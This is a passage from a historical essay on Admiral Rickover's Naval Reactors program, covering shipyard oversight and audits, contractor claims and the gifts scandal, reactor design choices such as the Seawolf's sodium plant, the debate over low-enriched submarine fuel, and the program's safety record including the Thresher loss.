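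Rickover therefore banned social contact between field staff and contractors, and the ban covered their families. According to Yang, he told one representative, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs". Representatives also had a career reason to keep their distance. Most senior engineers at headquarters had once been field representatives, so an ambitious representative needed to impress their superiors at headquarters rather than the shipyard.

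Each representative sent Rickover a weekly letter and attached his assistants' reports on their own inspections. The representative saw each report only after the assistant had signed it, and he could not change the wording. He could add comments or cross out a paragraph he thought minor, but the crossed-out text had to remain legible, so a shipyard that had won him over would still have had to win over his assistants.

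Rickover was suspicious of letters that reported no problems. His suspicion discouraged lazy inspection but probably also encouraged inspectors to find something to complain about.

### What was wrong, but not how to fix it

Representatives, like the engineers at headquarters, had to let the contractor find the solution so that it stayed responsible for the result. But Rickover also expected them to get things changed, not just write reports, and he said the work took "God-like qualities".

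Suppose that a representative finds dirt in the piping of a reactor system. He can show the managers which standard they have broken, ask what they plan to do about it, and tell Rickover if the answer is poor. If he tells them to replace a supervisor and the dirt comes back, they can blame him. His influence therefore depended a good deal on the managers' knowing that Rickover might telephone the company himself. (At the Shippingport power station, the representative could also shut the reactor down.)

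The rule could cause delay, because an inspector who knew the answer had to wait while the yard worked it out. But in private shipyards, the risk of cost claims was another reason to follow it. A company could ask for more money if the government changed the work it had ordered, so it might later cite an inspector's casual suggestion to justify a higher bill. Duncan reports that Naval Reactors applied the same technical standards to private and naval yards but worded its recommendations to private yards more carefully.

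### A week at a shipyard

By the late 1960s, Naval Reactors needed a better way to compare and improve the yards. In 1968 Rickover brought Gene Rogers, his representative at Pearl Harbor, back to Washington to keep track of all of them. Rogers and his colleagues gradually developed a week-long audit. Each yard got a month or two of notice, because the aim was to find the causes of poor work, not to catch people out. The auditors judged the work against written instructions, as far as they could, rather than their own opinions.

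Duncan describes one audit from around 1980. The team had about a dozen members, three of whom looked only at radiation control, and no yard employees could join it. The field representative, who knew the team was also assessing him, briefed them at 7 a.m. on Monday. He thought the yard had too few test engineers and that the ones it had were under strain. The shipyard commander and his staff then gave their own account of the yard's problems.

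A specialist from Knolls had already started reviewing the X-ray films of welds. In several hours he found one mistake, a film in the wrong file. A specialist from another yard's field office checked the ultrasonic tests of every brazed joint that Naval Reactors was responsible for on one ship. He then went through a submarine's engine room, reading valve tags and looking at how the yard kept dirt out of the reactor system.

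In a "vertical audit", the auditors followed one fairly complicated job from beginning to end. They began with the first work order and the signature of the engineer who authorized it. They checked which drawings, manuals and tools the workers had received, and how the yard had bought the material and controlled the quality of the work. They then looked at the final signature, which on some documents meant that the signer had personally watched the work and certified that it was correct.

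One auditor was puzzled to find a job marked satisfactory before anyone had tested the component. The yard explained, reasonably, that nobody could test it until the larger system around it was running again.

A vertical audit can expose mistakes that fall between departments, each of which might pass its own inspection. But it covers only one job, so the team also examined how the yard checked itself. The yard's quality inspectors were showing their preliminary reports to the people they had just audited. This let those people explain apparent failings, but also gave them a chance to press for changes to the reports. The yard also used supply officers to check incoming material, and they often didn't know enough to tell whether it was good.

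Two engineers auditing a shipyard watched a yard board test a young man for a better-paid job in radiation control. The board asked what he would do if a hose broke and spilled slightly radioactive water in a dry dock. Rickover later asked how the engineers could be sure the yard hadn't picked its best candidates for them to watch.

The team's other findings included late preparations for a refueling and a crane operators' exam that reused old questions. Many of the best engineers were in offices when the yard needed them on the waterfront. The auditors finished editing their report at about 2:30 on Friday morning, so that the commander could read it before Rickover arrived that afternoon.

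Rickover met the commander and about two dozen of his staff, questioned them on the most important items, and told them he had heard many promises and seen few results. The auditors did not socialize with the yard's staff afterward.

Rickover sometimes doubted that the audits did much good. A less competent commander, or a new manager at a private yard who cared more about finances than the work, could soon undo the improvements. The advance notice also let a yard tidy up, though months of signed records would have been harder to fix than a dirty workshop.

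### The claims of the 1970s

Even if inspectors declined dinners with shipbuilders, the Navy still depended on those companies for submarines. In the 1970s several companies that were losing money on Navy ships filed claims, which are demands for extra payment on the grounds that the customer changed the work or made it more expensive. Shipyards could lose heavily because their contracts had price ceilings. The laboratory operators had little need for claims because the government reimbursed their costs.

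In March 1976, Newport News Shipbuilding filed its claim for $894 million on 14 nuclear ships (seven submarines, five cruisers and two aircraft carriers). The claim filled 64 volumes and had 264 items, including one for costs that arose when the Navy recruited the company's employees. These figures come from *Information On Three Investigations By The Department Of Justice Into Navy Shipbuilding* (1985), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress.

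General Dynamics' Electric Boat division followed in December 1976 with claims of $544 million on 18 *Los Angeles*-class attack submarines. A year later it warned the Navy that the total could reach $843 million. In March 1978 it gave 30 days' notice that it would stop work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *General Dynamics Corp* (1985), a chronology drawn from press reports.

Litton's claims led to a third large settlement, over assault ships and destroyers that had no reactors. Litton argued that design changes had raised its costs. GAO's *The Secretary of the Navy's Proposal To Use Public Law 85-804* (1978) accepted that help was apparently necessary because the dispute was endangering the company's finances.

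Rickover thought the Navy should investigate the companies before paying them. In June 1976 he told a congressional subcommittee that the Newport News claims were greatly exaggerated and unsupported, and in December 1977 he raised similar concerns about Electric Boat. His business group examined the claims and documented those it thought were false. Naval Reactors had long used its own staff to check the figures in suppliers' designs, and it now did the same with their bills.

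The Navy settled with both Electric Boat and Litton in 1978 under Public Law 85-804, which lets the President change contracts in the interest of national defense without regard to certain other laws. GAO's *The 1978 Navy Shipbuilding Claim Settlement at Electric Boat* (1984) sets out how the two sides covered an expected loss of $843 million:

- The Navy raised the contract price by $125 million to settle the existing claims.
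- The Navy paid another $359 million as relief under the law.
- Electric Boat absorbed the remaining $359 million.

The Navy's share was therefore $484 million, or 57 percent. Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* gives $634 million, but that figure appears to include up to $150 million that the Navy promised toward later overruns and inflation, which were not part of the $843 million.

Newport News settled for about $44 million in February 1977 and $164 million in October 1978. Both yards got about 23 percent of what they asked for on their claims. This suggests that the claims were inflated, but not necessarily dishonest, since companies often ask for more than they expect to get. The extra $359 million for Electric Boat was relief for a supplier that the Navy needed, so it is little evidence of who caused the loss.

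Rickover bitterly criticized the Electric Boat settlement. U.S. Senate resolutions in 1978 proposed disapproving both that settlement and Litton's, but the Navy went ahead. By July 1983 General Dynamics, Electric Boat's parent company, had written off $487 million on the two contracts, though GAO noted that the company's submarine business as a whole was still profitable.

### Were the claims fraudulent?

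The Navy board that reviewed the Newport News claim identified 47 of its 264 items as potentially fraudulent. In February 1978 the Navy asked the Justice Department to investigate Newport News and Electric Boat. It had already referred Lockheed Shipbuilding. The department declined to prosecute any of them.

The Newport News investigation shows how hard it was to turn suspicion into a case. It moved between three offices in five and a half years, and nobody worked on it for the first three months of 1982. Prosecutors in Richmond recommended closing it, while those in Alexandria wanted to continue until they got indictments. One Alexandria prosecutor told GAO that they could have asked a grand jury for an indictment over a ventilation item worth about $1 million. They did not ask because they hoped to prove a wider conspiracy, but the Justice Department closed the case in August 1983.

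The Congressional Research Service reports that Justice Department attorneys and the FBI recommended charging Electric Boat and two of its top officials, and that higher officials overruled them. The department closed the case in December 1981. A senior official later said that some of the claims rested on "inventive and farfetched theories" but that there was no clear evidence of criminal intent.

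In 1984 the department reopened the investigation with help from Takis Veliotis, the yard's former general manager. He had fled to Greece before a grand jury indicted him for taking kickbacks, which made him a questionable witness. By then it was too late to bring the original fraud charges, so the new grand jury looked at possible perjury and obstruction of justice instead. The investigation was still open in August 1985.

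Rickover evidently had reasonable grounds for suspicion, since several fraud investigators wanted to bring charges, but he never got a public finding that he was right. He didn't share the shipbuilders' interests, but years of fighting them could have made him too ready to believe the worst of them.

### The shipbuilders' case

Electric Boat said the Navy had supplied plans without enough detail and then ordered many design changes after construction began. The Navy mostly blamed the yard's management, but each side admitted some fault. In March 1981, after an admiral told Congress that faulty welds and inferior steel had delayed the submarines, Veliotis blamed Navy designers, inspectors and equipment for the delays. His testimony shows why Naval Reactors was so careful about what its inspectors told a private yard.

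Inflation was another cause that the yard could not control. By July 1983, GAO was reporting a forecast that inflation costs on the two contracts would exceed the settlement's allowance by $110 million.

Rickover's strict standards may have added to the cost of nuclear ships, but they can't explain the whole dispute. Litton had similar trouble with ships he did not control, and GAO's *Two Navy Ship Contracts Modified by Public Law 85-804* (1980) found that design problems emerged early in those contracts.

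Rickover thought one root cause was hasty hiring at private yards, which brought delays and overruns. GAO reports that the Defense Department agreed. The Navy was also partly responsible, because it ordered all 18 attack submarines from Electric Boat within three years and in 1974 gave the same yard the first of the much larger Trident missile submarines.

Rickover's more serious charge, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Rickover says sub yards gouging US on overruns* (1981), was that both submarine builders knowingly bid too low and made up the difference with claims. A 1985 congressional staff report supported part of this, concluding that Electric Boat had hidden overruns on its first seven submarines when it bid for the other eleven. General Dynamics replied that its bids were honest. Both sides could be partly right, because a company that bids too low can still face extra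 costs from real design changes.

In 1981 Rickover urged Congress to consider buying the essential shipyards and paying contractors to manage them, as the government already did at Bettis and Knolls. This would have removed most of the reason for claims, but the government would have paid for any overrun in full.

Withholding contracts that year proved quicker and more effective than years of fraud investigations. Electric Boat had filed an $18.9 million claim for the cost of correcting its own faulty work on the submarine *Bremerton*, arguing that the Navy had agreed to insure it. Navy Secretary John Lehman said on September 15 that the yard would not get the ninth Trident until it dropped the claim, and the company set the claim aside the next day. Lehman had also moved three attack submarines to Newport News without competition. His threat would have been weaker if Electric Boat had been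 the only yard able to build attack submarines.

### The admiral's gifts

In 1984 congressional investigators found that General Dynamics had given Rickover $1,125 worth of jewelry and recorded it in its books as ten retirement watches. A Navy board then counted $67,628.33 in gifts from the company between 1961 and 1977, or about $4,000 a year.

The jewelry was a pair of diamond earrings and a jade pendant. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* gives a slightly higher total and reports that the company also paid $16,200 for 504 chauffeured trips and $1,871 to clean Rickover's suits. He had a standing request for 30 to 50 pounds of fresh fish at each submarine launching. Time also reports that when he admired a horn-handled fruit knife, the company had a laboratory identify the horn, sent for more, and made him a dozen knives. He also accepted gifts from Newport News, and from General Electric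 and Westinghouse, the companies that ran his laboratories.

On May 21, 1985, Lehman sent Rickover a letter of censure that carried no punishment. Lehman fined General Dynamics $676,283, ten times the value of the gifts. This was the most the law allowed, but only about a thousandth of the price of one attack submarine.

Rickover admitted taking the gifts but said his conscience was clear. "No gratuity or favor ever affected any decision I made," he said in a statement. The board had found no evidence that he favored any contractor. Lehman, who had ended Rickover's career three years earlier and had little reason to protect him, agreed, and called him "always rigorous" in negotiations with General Dynamics.

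The best evidence of Rickover's independence is that he pressed for a fraud investigation of the company that had given him the gifts. The dates weaken this evidence a little, because the last gifts on the board's list were from 1977 and he took his concerns about Electric Boat to Congress in December of that year. But Duncan traces Rickover's campaign against lax private shipyards to the mid-1960s, so he was criticizing shipbuilders for much of the time he was accepting their gifts.

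The gifts were an abuse of Rickover's position even if he never did the company a favor in return. The board found that he had encouraged or even demanded many of them, and executives saw them as a cost of keeping him happy. A shipbuilder that depended on his approval could hardly refuse. Rickover said he had passed most of the "trinkets" on to members of Congress and their wives. If so, his suppliers were helping to pay for the friendships that protected him from the Navy.

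The field offices were not designed to catch this. Their reports went straight to the director, so they could expose a dishonest yard manager or a careless representative, but an inspector who noticed the director's chauffeured trips would have had to report them to the director himself. Congressional investigators uncovered the jewelry only after he had retired. An office modeled on Naval Reactors could reduce this risk cheaply by having an outside auditor review its director's dealings with suppliers, which requires no knowledge of reactors.

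## Conservatism: the Seawolf reactor and the cost of central design control

A director's excessive attachment to one kind of reactor is harder for an auditor to detect than gifts the director has accepted. Naval Reactors has put only water-cooled plants into its ships since the late 1950s, and it describes its designs as conservative. In a conservative design, parts can withstand much more than they need to. The design also uses proven materials and simple systems, and it goes to sea only after a full-scale prototype has run on land.

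### Rickover's design rules

Congress's Joint Economic Committee published Rickover's design principles in 1982, the year he left. The most important were:

- Do not commit ships and crews to "highly developmental and untried systems and concepts".
- Use only materials that experience has proved in the same kind of job, and prefer those that leave the most room for mistakes in buying, manufacture and maintenance.
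- Include enough backup that the plant can survive equipment failures, which will certainly happen, without harm to the ship or crew.
- Make the plant stable enough to need little help from its operators during ordinary changes, and let them control it directly instead of relying on automatic systems.
- Test each new reactor in a land prototype of the same design, and run accelerated life tests on critical parts.

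Water suits these rules well because it is both the coolant and the moderator. If the power rises too far, the water heats up and expands, so it slows fewer neutrons and the reaction weakens without anyone touching a control (Naval Gazing, 2021).

The early program could not have obeyed all of these rules. The *Nautilus* was an untried system, and Rickover approved the alloy for its fuel before anyone had melted an ingot of it. He published the rules after three decades of success with water-cooled reactors, so they favor that kind of reactor.

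### What sodium promised

Sodium metal stays liquid from about 98°C to almost 900°C, so it can carry heat out of a very hot core without the high pressure a water plant needs. A sodium plant could therefore produce superheated steam, which is hotter and drier than a water plant's steam and yields more work in a turbine. Naval Gazing reports that most people who considered the choice in the 1940s preferred liquid metal because it offered more power from a smaller, lighter plant.

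Sodium's disadvantages were just as basic. Neutrons turn some of the sodium into a radioactive form that gives off penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of about 15 hours, so about a third of that radioactivity remains a day after shutdown. The main radioactive product in reactor water has a half-life of about seven seconds, so a crew can get to a water-cooled plant much sooner. Sodium also solidifies in any pipe that cools below its melting point, so the pipes need heaters. It reacts violently with water too, and only a tube wall separated the two where the plant made steam.

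General Electric's engineers at Knolls tried to make that wall safe by building the steam generators with double-walled tubes and putting mercury between the walls. If mercury turned up in the sodium, or steam in the mercury, one of the walls was leaking. The valves and pumps needed similar precautions. The company built the prototype at West Milton, New York, inside a steel sphere 225 feet across.

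### The leaks

The prototype first went critical in March 1955, two years after the water-cooled one in Idaho. It ran well at first, covering the equivalent of more than 2,000 miles at full power in June, and it soon supplied electricity to the public through a small generator. In July, however, operators found mercury in the sodium. By the end of the summer each superheater, which heats the steam further, had also developed a leak. The operators could bypass the superheaters and run at lower power, but Knolls didn't get both steam loops working again until January 1956.

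By then it was too late to put new equipment in the *Seawolf* without delaying the ship. The submarine's plant ran well at low power in June and July 1956, but during a full-power run on August 19, the steam piping cracked in two places and a superheater leaked. The designers had replaced the mercury with an alloy of sodium and potassium, and escaping alloy had made the corrosion worse.

Rickover told the Atomic Energy Commission in early November that he would replace the reactor with a water-cooled one. He called sodium plants "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair, and said that even a small fault could shut one down for a long time.

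The *Seawolf* finished its first sea trials in February 1957 on reduced power, but then did much better than this history would suggest. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Seawolf II*, it submerged on August 7, 1958, and stayed down until October 6. The history website NR-HA lists 13,761 nautical miles for that voyage and 71,611 miles in total on the sodium plant. The first core of the *Nautilus* had lasted about 62,000 miles. American Nuclear Society's *Seawolf Tries Sodium* adds that nobody had to enter the reactor compartment in about two years of operation.

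But the ship never delivered the performance that had made sodium attractive. Without its superheaters, it could reach only about 60 percent of full power according to the American Nuclear Society's *A Small But Nagging Point*, or 80 percent according to the naval analyst Sutton. It also saved no space, because the reactor compartment had to be large to preserve the hull's diameter and strength. The compartment later had room for a water-cooled plant. The ship returned to its builder in December 1958 and was out of commission for conversion to that plant until September 1960.

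### Was it a fair trial?

Rickover gave sodium a more serious trial than someone with a closed mind would have. He tested it in a full-scale prototype and a warship, and gave up only after both had leaked. Running two designs in parallel also let him abandon sodium. If the *Nautilus* had failed, he would have had to fix the *Seawolf*'s steam generators, however long it took.

However, the trial also compared two laboratories, and Knolls was weaker at this kind of work because it was still adjusting from general research to naval engineering. Its next submarine reactor was also slow to develop, even though it used water. Knolls started the project in 1953, but the prototype did not run until August 1958. By then Bettis had developed a newer reactor, and the first submarine designed for it, the *Skipjack*, had already been launched. Knolls was therefore probably responsible for some of the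 delay on the *Seawolf*, but the leaks and the difficulty of repairing them had much more to do with the coolant.

Rickover had considered canceling the water project at Knolls or moving it to Bettis. He kept it going partly because he wanted Westinghouse to have a competitor in water reactors. In a talk published by the American Nuclear Society (2012), an advocate of sodium reactors describes the original arrangement as a contest between two great companies. The companies still competed after 1956, but only on water reactors.

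A dispute over gas cooling is better evidence of how open Rickover was to other people's ideas. In 1955 General Electric proposed to work with the ship designers Gibbs & Cox and the Bath Iron Works shipyard on a study of reactors for surface ships. The company later offered to pay a quarter of the cost if it could choose the staff and direct the work by itself. Rickover thought the proposal was an attempt to win contracts. He argued that everybody wanted a lighter and cheaper reactor, but an engineer could not work backward from that wish and needed a sound principle that would make one possible. He also suspected the company of moving its best people out of Knolls.

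Admiral Mumma, chief of the Bureau of Ships, approved the study anyway. In July 1957 the three companies recommended a gas-cooled reactor for a destroyer or frigate. Rickover's engineers had already rejected gas cooling for naval use, and they easily refuted the claim that it would save much weight, but Rickover did not get the idea dropped until late 1958.

Rickover seems to have been right about the engineering, but Mumma and Admiral Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, worried about whether the Navy should let one group decide which kinds of reactor were possible. Rickover's complete certainty did not reassure them. They had no competent, neutral judge, because the only other advice came from companies that wanted the work.

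### The critics' case

Norman Polmar, a naval analyst, made the best-known case against Rickover's conservatism in two books, a 1982 biography with Thomas Allen and *Cold War Submarines* (2004) with Kenneth Moore. Paul Schratz summarized much of it when he reviewed the biography in the Naval Submarine League's *Admiral Rickover and the Cult of Personality* (1983). Schratz concluded that the father of one technological revolution is "in the ideal position to stamp out the next one". He complained that Naval Reactors never looked at sodium again, even after twenty years of progress in nuclear technology. He also wrote that Rickover discouraged work on lightweight reactors at the Office of Naval Research and elsewhere. Nobody followed up a proposal to combine a small reactor for cruising with gas turbines for high speed.

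The *Skipjack*'s reactor lends this charge some support. It produced only about as much power as the one in the *Nautilus*, and the ship got much of its extra speed from a new whale-shaped hull. The Navy then put the same type of reactor into nearly a hundred submarines. This simplified training and spare parts, but later classes were bigger and therefore slower.

The *Los Angeles* class, which entered service in 1976, recovered the lost speed with a much larger power plant. By published estimates, it had about twice the horsepower of the previous class and displaced about 50 percent more. The power needed to drive a submerged hull rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so doubling the power raises the speed by only about a quarter, and less if the hull grows too. Critics therefore cared about power density, the power a plant produces for its size and weight. They also complained that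 the designers had lightened the hull to offset the weight of the machinery, so the new boats could not dive as deep as the old ones.

The New York Review of Books reported that each boat cost more than $600 million by the early 1980s. Some groups in the Navy wanted smaller nuclear submarines or a return to diesel-electric ones, since the Navy could have bought three or four times as many for the same money. A U.S. House committee had sided with Rickover in the 96th Congress (1979–1980). It wanted the Navy to keep building the class, urgently design an improved version, and have at least 90 of the most capable attack submarines before turning to less capable ones.

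Meanwhile the Soviet Union had built a submarine that could outrun all of them, Project 705, which NATO called the Alfa. It had a titanium hull, a reactor cooled by a liquid mixture of lead and bismuth, and a top speed of more than 40 knots. By published estimates it displaced less than half as much as a *Los Angeles* boat and had well over twice the power per ton. Automation cut the crew to about 30, according to Navypedia. Louis Roddis, who had been with Rickover at Oak Ridge, pointed out that the United States had nothing like it.

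### Faster submarines that spent years in repair

Pursuing that speed led to a fatal accident aboard K-27, the Soviet Navy's first liquid-metal submarine, launched in 1962 with two lead-bismuth reactors. The designers did not yet understand how pure the coolant had to be. *The fatal meltdown at sea aboard the lead-bismuth cooled Soviet submarine K-27* (Touran, 2024) describes how lead oxides built up and oil contaminated the coolant. In 1968 the debris blocked part of the coolant flow, fuel melted, and nine of the crew died.

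The Alfas also had reactor trouble. Lead-bismuth solidifies at about 125°C, so an Alfa in port had to be heated from shore or keep its reactor running. On the first boat, K-64, the coolant froze and ruined the plant, and the Soviet Navy cut the boat in two, according to Weapons and Warfare. The chief designer lost his position in 1974, and the rest of the class was delayed while engineers worked on the fault. The next to enter service, K-123, had a major reactor failure after only five years, according to The War Zone's *This Is The World’s Fastest Production Submarine’s Crazy Molten Metal Cooled Reactor*. The designers had not intended the crew to do maintenance under way, whereas Rickover demanded that a crew be able to repair its plant at sea.

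According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear-Powered Ships*, Russia eventually gave up on lead-bismuth reactors for submarines and kept its pressurized-water reactors. Its navy had used liquid-metal reactors in service and had good reason to value the speed they offered, but it settled on the same kind of reactor as Rickover.

That supports him, but less directly than it seems to. The Soviet Navy also had serious accidents with water-cooled reactors, so the coolant can't be the whole explanation. Lead-bismuth also freezes more easily than sodium but, unlike sodium, does not react violently with water. The American civilian breeder program is a closer test of whether Naval Reactors should have gone back to sodium. The government kept funding sodium-cooled reactors in that program long after Rickover had given them up. Bovey mentions serious problems with the heat exchangers, so the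 difficulty that Knolls could not overcome had evidently persisted.

Polmar and Moore also blamed the lack of competition in American design. In *A Further Comment on Cold War Submarines*, the naval historian Friedman replies that the Soviets had little competition either. The Soviet design bureaus mostly specialized in different kinds of submarine, and a single organization developed the reactors. He adds that speed and diving depth are a poor way to compare submarines, because American boats had much better sonar and were far quieter for a very long time.

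Rickover can't take all the credit for the quietness. Friedman writes that he opposed rafting, which means mounting machinery on a separate platform to keep its vibration away from the hull. He wanted electric drive instead, and lost. In a letter published by the Naval Submarine League, Polmar and Moore write that he also lost when he argued against quieting the *Thresher* class, against submarines with a single propeller, and against vertical missile tubes in the *Los Angeles* class. They think the Navy might have done better if he had lost more often. They say he refused to believe that the Soviet Union was building titanium hulls, which delayed torpedoes that could reach deep-diving submarines.

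The Navy did best where somebody outside Naval Reactors had the knowledge and authority to disagree. Naval architects could overrule Rickover on a hull or a machinery mounting, but nobody had comparable standing on reactors.

Naval Reactors did improve its reactor designs. The third core of the *Nautilus* cost about $3 million, compared with $4 million for the first, and lasted 140,000 miles, more than twice as far. In 1965 it started up the prototype for the *Narwhal*, which could circulate its coolant without noisy pumps at lower power. Rickover opposed the missile tubes because he wanted something more ambitious, a new class of missile submarine with a bigger reactor. He focused on endurance, reliability and sometimes silence, and was willing to give up compactness. That seems a sensible choice for a submarine on long patrols, though the Navy's leaders had little way of finding out what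 the alternatives would have cost.

### The argument over low-enriched fuel

Critics now make the same complaint about fuel. American naval reactors burn uranium that is at least 93 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily, and that can also be used in a bomb. Low-enriched uranium, which is less than 20 percent uranium-235, is not practical for a bomb. The physicist Frank von Hippel and other arms-control specialists worry that a country could enrich uranium to weapons grade, say it was for submarines, and point to the United States as a precedent.

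The engineering objection is mainly about space. To hold the same amount of uranium-235, a core at 20 percent enrichment needs more than four times as much uranium in total. Some of the other uranium turns into plutonium, which also splits and makes up a little of the difference. The core must therefore be larger, run out sooner, or use a fuel that packs uranium more tightly. France runs its submarines on low-enriched fuel and refuels them about every ten years, while the newest American submarines are meant to run for life on one core.

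Naval Reactors told Congress in 1995 that low-enriched fuel was feasible but would raise costs and bring the Navy no technical benefit. It was more open to the idea in 2014, when it reported that an advanced fuel might reduce the penalty, though success was not certain. In its 2016 research plan, it estimated that developing such a fuel would take about $1 billion and 15 years. That November JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, examined a range of possible uranium densities for the fuel. The density largely determines how much bigger a life-of-ship core would have to be.

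In 2018 the secretaries of the Navy and Energy opposed the change in a letter quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. They argued that it would produce a reactor that was "inherently less capable, more expensive" and unlikely to last the life of a submarine. Congress kept funding the research for a time.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, tried to restart the effort in August 2025. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (Foster 2025) proposed another $40 million for research and a study of the next attack submarine. The study would keep the planned hull diameter and power plant but allow a longer hull to fit a low-enriched core that would last the life of the ship. It would use JASON's range of fuel densities and compare the loss of performance with that from the Virginia Payload Module, a section the Navy is adding to some submarines to carry more missiles.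 This is a clever comparison because the Navy has already accepted a longer submarine in return for missiles, and the study would estimate how much performance a similar change would sacrifice for arms control.

Policy in 2026 still favors highly enriched fuel. Houston told the Senate that life-of-ship cores for the new *Columbia*-class missile submarines were entering serial production, and that his office was helping to plan enough uranium enrichment to supply naval reactors into the next century. GAO reports that the country can't produce enriched uranium for national security uses and that the existing stock will run out in the coming decades. Once the government has paid for a new plant to make highly enriched uranium, switching to a different fuel will be harder to justify.

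Rickover's first rule helps distinguish caution that lowers risk from caution that protects an existing design. The rule is against committing ships and crews to untried systems, and testing a fuel sample in a test reactor commits neither. Safety is therefore a weak reason not to test an unproven fuel, though it is a strong reason to keep that fuel out of a submarine. Naval Reactors could fairly object that it has few fuel specialists and needs them for the *Columbia* class. That objection is about priorities, and people outside the office can weigh it without being able to design a reactor.

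Rickover's handling of the *Seawolf* passes this test, because he let engineers build the rival plant and could cite its leaks when he abandoned it. His office's later lack of interest in sodium is harder to defend, even if he was probably right that water was better. Foster's amendment would have paid for the fuel research from the government's nonproliferation budget, so Naval Reactors would not have had to spend its own money testing a rival to its fuel. Naval Reactors would still have decided whether to use the new fuel in a ship.

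## Safety: what the record counts and what explains it

Naval Reactors' safety record is its best argument for trusting its judgment on matters such as fuel and coolants. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program claims that it has never had a reactor accident, or a release of radioactivity with "an adverse effect on human health or the quality of the environment". The newest count of its experience is more than 7,700 reactor-years from 273 reactors, according to a program description in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*.

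Engineers usually call an event a reactor accident only if it damages the core or they lose control of the chain reaction. A submarine can therefore sink with its whole crew without a reactor accident, and a leak counts against the safety record only if it does harm.

### Doses, injury claims and harbor mud

The radiation doses are very low. Federal rules allow a worker 5 rem a year (the rem measures radiation dose by its likely effect on the body). *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford 2026) reports that in 2025 shipyard workers received an average of 0.009 rem and fleet personnel 0.006 rem. Everyone's doses together came to 340 rem, about 2 percent of the total in 1966, the peak year. Nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

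Mueller and colleagues estimate that an extra 1 rem over a career, slightly more than the program's average, raises a worker's risk of dying from cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent. An effect this small is almost impossible to detect. A New York University study of 85,498 enlisted submariners found 584 cancer deaths, when 685 would be expected at the general death rate. But the Navy picks healthy people for submarines, so their death rate should be below average anyway. One other study, of a limited group, found that the risk of leukemia rose slightly with dose.

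Injury claims are harder to interpret because the program decides which ones to count. Its table lists 1,902 claims, of which 73 succeeded, and the Navy considers all 73 awards unjustified. In 2020 the program found that the table had omitted 43 awards to veterans. Since 2023 it has left out new veterans' claims, arguing that the Department of Veterans Affairs grants them without good medical evidence. The department granted 128 in 2025. The Navy is probably right about most of these, since 89 percent of the 2025 claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem. Even so, the table leaves out most of the recent awards.

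The program also measures the radioactivity it releases into the water. Since 1971 its ships and bases have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026). In 2025 the Navy took 1,306 samples of harbor mud and found no cobalt-60, the main radioactive product of corrosion in its reactors.

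The 0.002 curie does not include tritium, a weakly radioactive form of hydrogen. The fleet releases up to 200 curies of tritium a year, nearly all of it far out at sea, where far more occurs naturally. The Navy does this monitoring itself, and a Department of Energy laboratory checks some of the samples. The Environmental Protection Agency has run its own harbor surveys, but Mueller and colleagues now describe them only in the past tense.

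### The *Thresher*

The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, and neither loss counts as a reactor accident. The first was the *Thresher*, the lead ship of a class that could dive much deeper than earlier boats. Because the *Thresher* used an established type of propulsion plant, Naval Reactors was responsible only for the reactor and its supporting systems. Duncan writes that Rickover and his engineers worried about the schedule, which put several sister ships under construction before the *Thresher* had been tested at sea.

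The new hull steel, HY-80, was difficult to weld. In 1959 David Leighton, the nuclear-power superintendent at Mare Island Naval Shipyard, found cracked welds in a submarine there and told Rickover. Rickover had every weld around the reactor compartment replaced, even though workers had to dismantle part of the reactor plant to reach them. On the rest of the hull, which was exposed to the same sea but was outside Rickover's authority, the shipyard checked only a sample of the welds and repaired the bad ones it found.

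Seawater pipes were another danger because they had to withstand the same pressure as the hull. Workers joined many of them by silver brazing, which fills the gap between two pipes with a melted alloy, and nobody had a reliable way to check the joints afterward. In November 1960 a brazed joint gave way on the diesel submarine *Barbel* near its maximum depth. The boat took on about 18 tons of water but reached the surface within three minutes. Portsmouth Naval Shipyard had built the *Barbel* and was then building the *Thresher*.

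On April 10, 1963, the *Thresher* was making a deep test dive about 200 miles off New England, after nine months of work at Portsmouth. The crew told an escort ship that they were having minor difficulties and were trying to blow the water out of the ballast tanks. The submarine then sank and broke up, killing all 129 people on board.

Some of the causes are fairly well established. During the work at Portsmouth, the yard tested 145 brazed joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent of them substandard, but it left most of the joints untested. Later trials on a sister ship, the *Tinosa*, showed that ice could block the air lines that emptied the ballast tanks, so the *Thresher* probably needed its engines to surface.

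The order of events is still disputed. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room and the water had knocked out electrical equipment. The reactor would then have shut down. Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustic analyst, argued from underwater recordings that an electrical failure stopped the reactor's coolant pumps first, and that there was no major flooding until the hull collapsed. Both accounts include a reactor shutdown, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Navy began releasing its inquiry papers in 2020, after a retired submarine captain sued for them, but they have not settled the question.

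The procedure after a shutdown may have made things worse. Crews were supposed to close the main steam valves to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. This protected the plant but cut off steam that could have briefly driven the submarine upward, and restarting the reactor took several minutes. Raymond McCoole, the *Thresher*'s reactor control officer, was ashore that day and later said he would have delayed closing the valves. Rickover replied to such criticism that the procedures were for normal conditions and never prevented a crew from doing what was needed to save the ship.

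After the *Thresher* sank, Naval Reactors changed the procedures so that crews could keep using the remaining steam and restart the reactor much faster. The change suggests that Naval Reactors had given too much weight to protecting the reactor and too little to the submarine's need for power. A safety record that counts only reactor accidents would not reveal that kind of mistake. The change doesn't prove that the old procedure sank the *Thresher*, because nobody knows what the men in the engine room did.

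### The *Scorpion* and the two wrecks

The *Scorpion* sank southwest of the Azores on May 22, 1968, with 99 people on board. A court of inquiry could not establish why. Later investigators have suggested a faulty torpedo, a battery explosion and several other causes, but none has found good evidence that the reactor was responsible.

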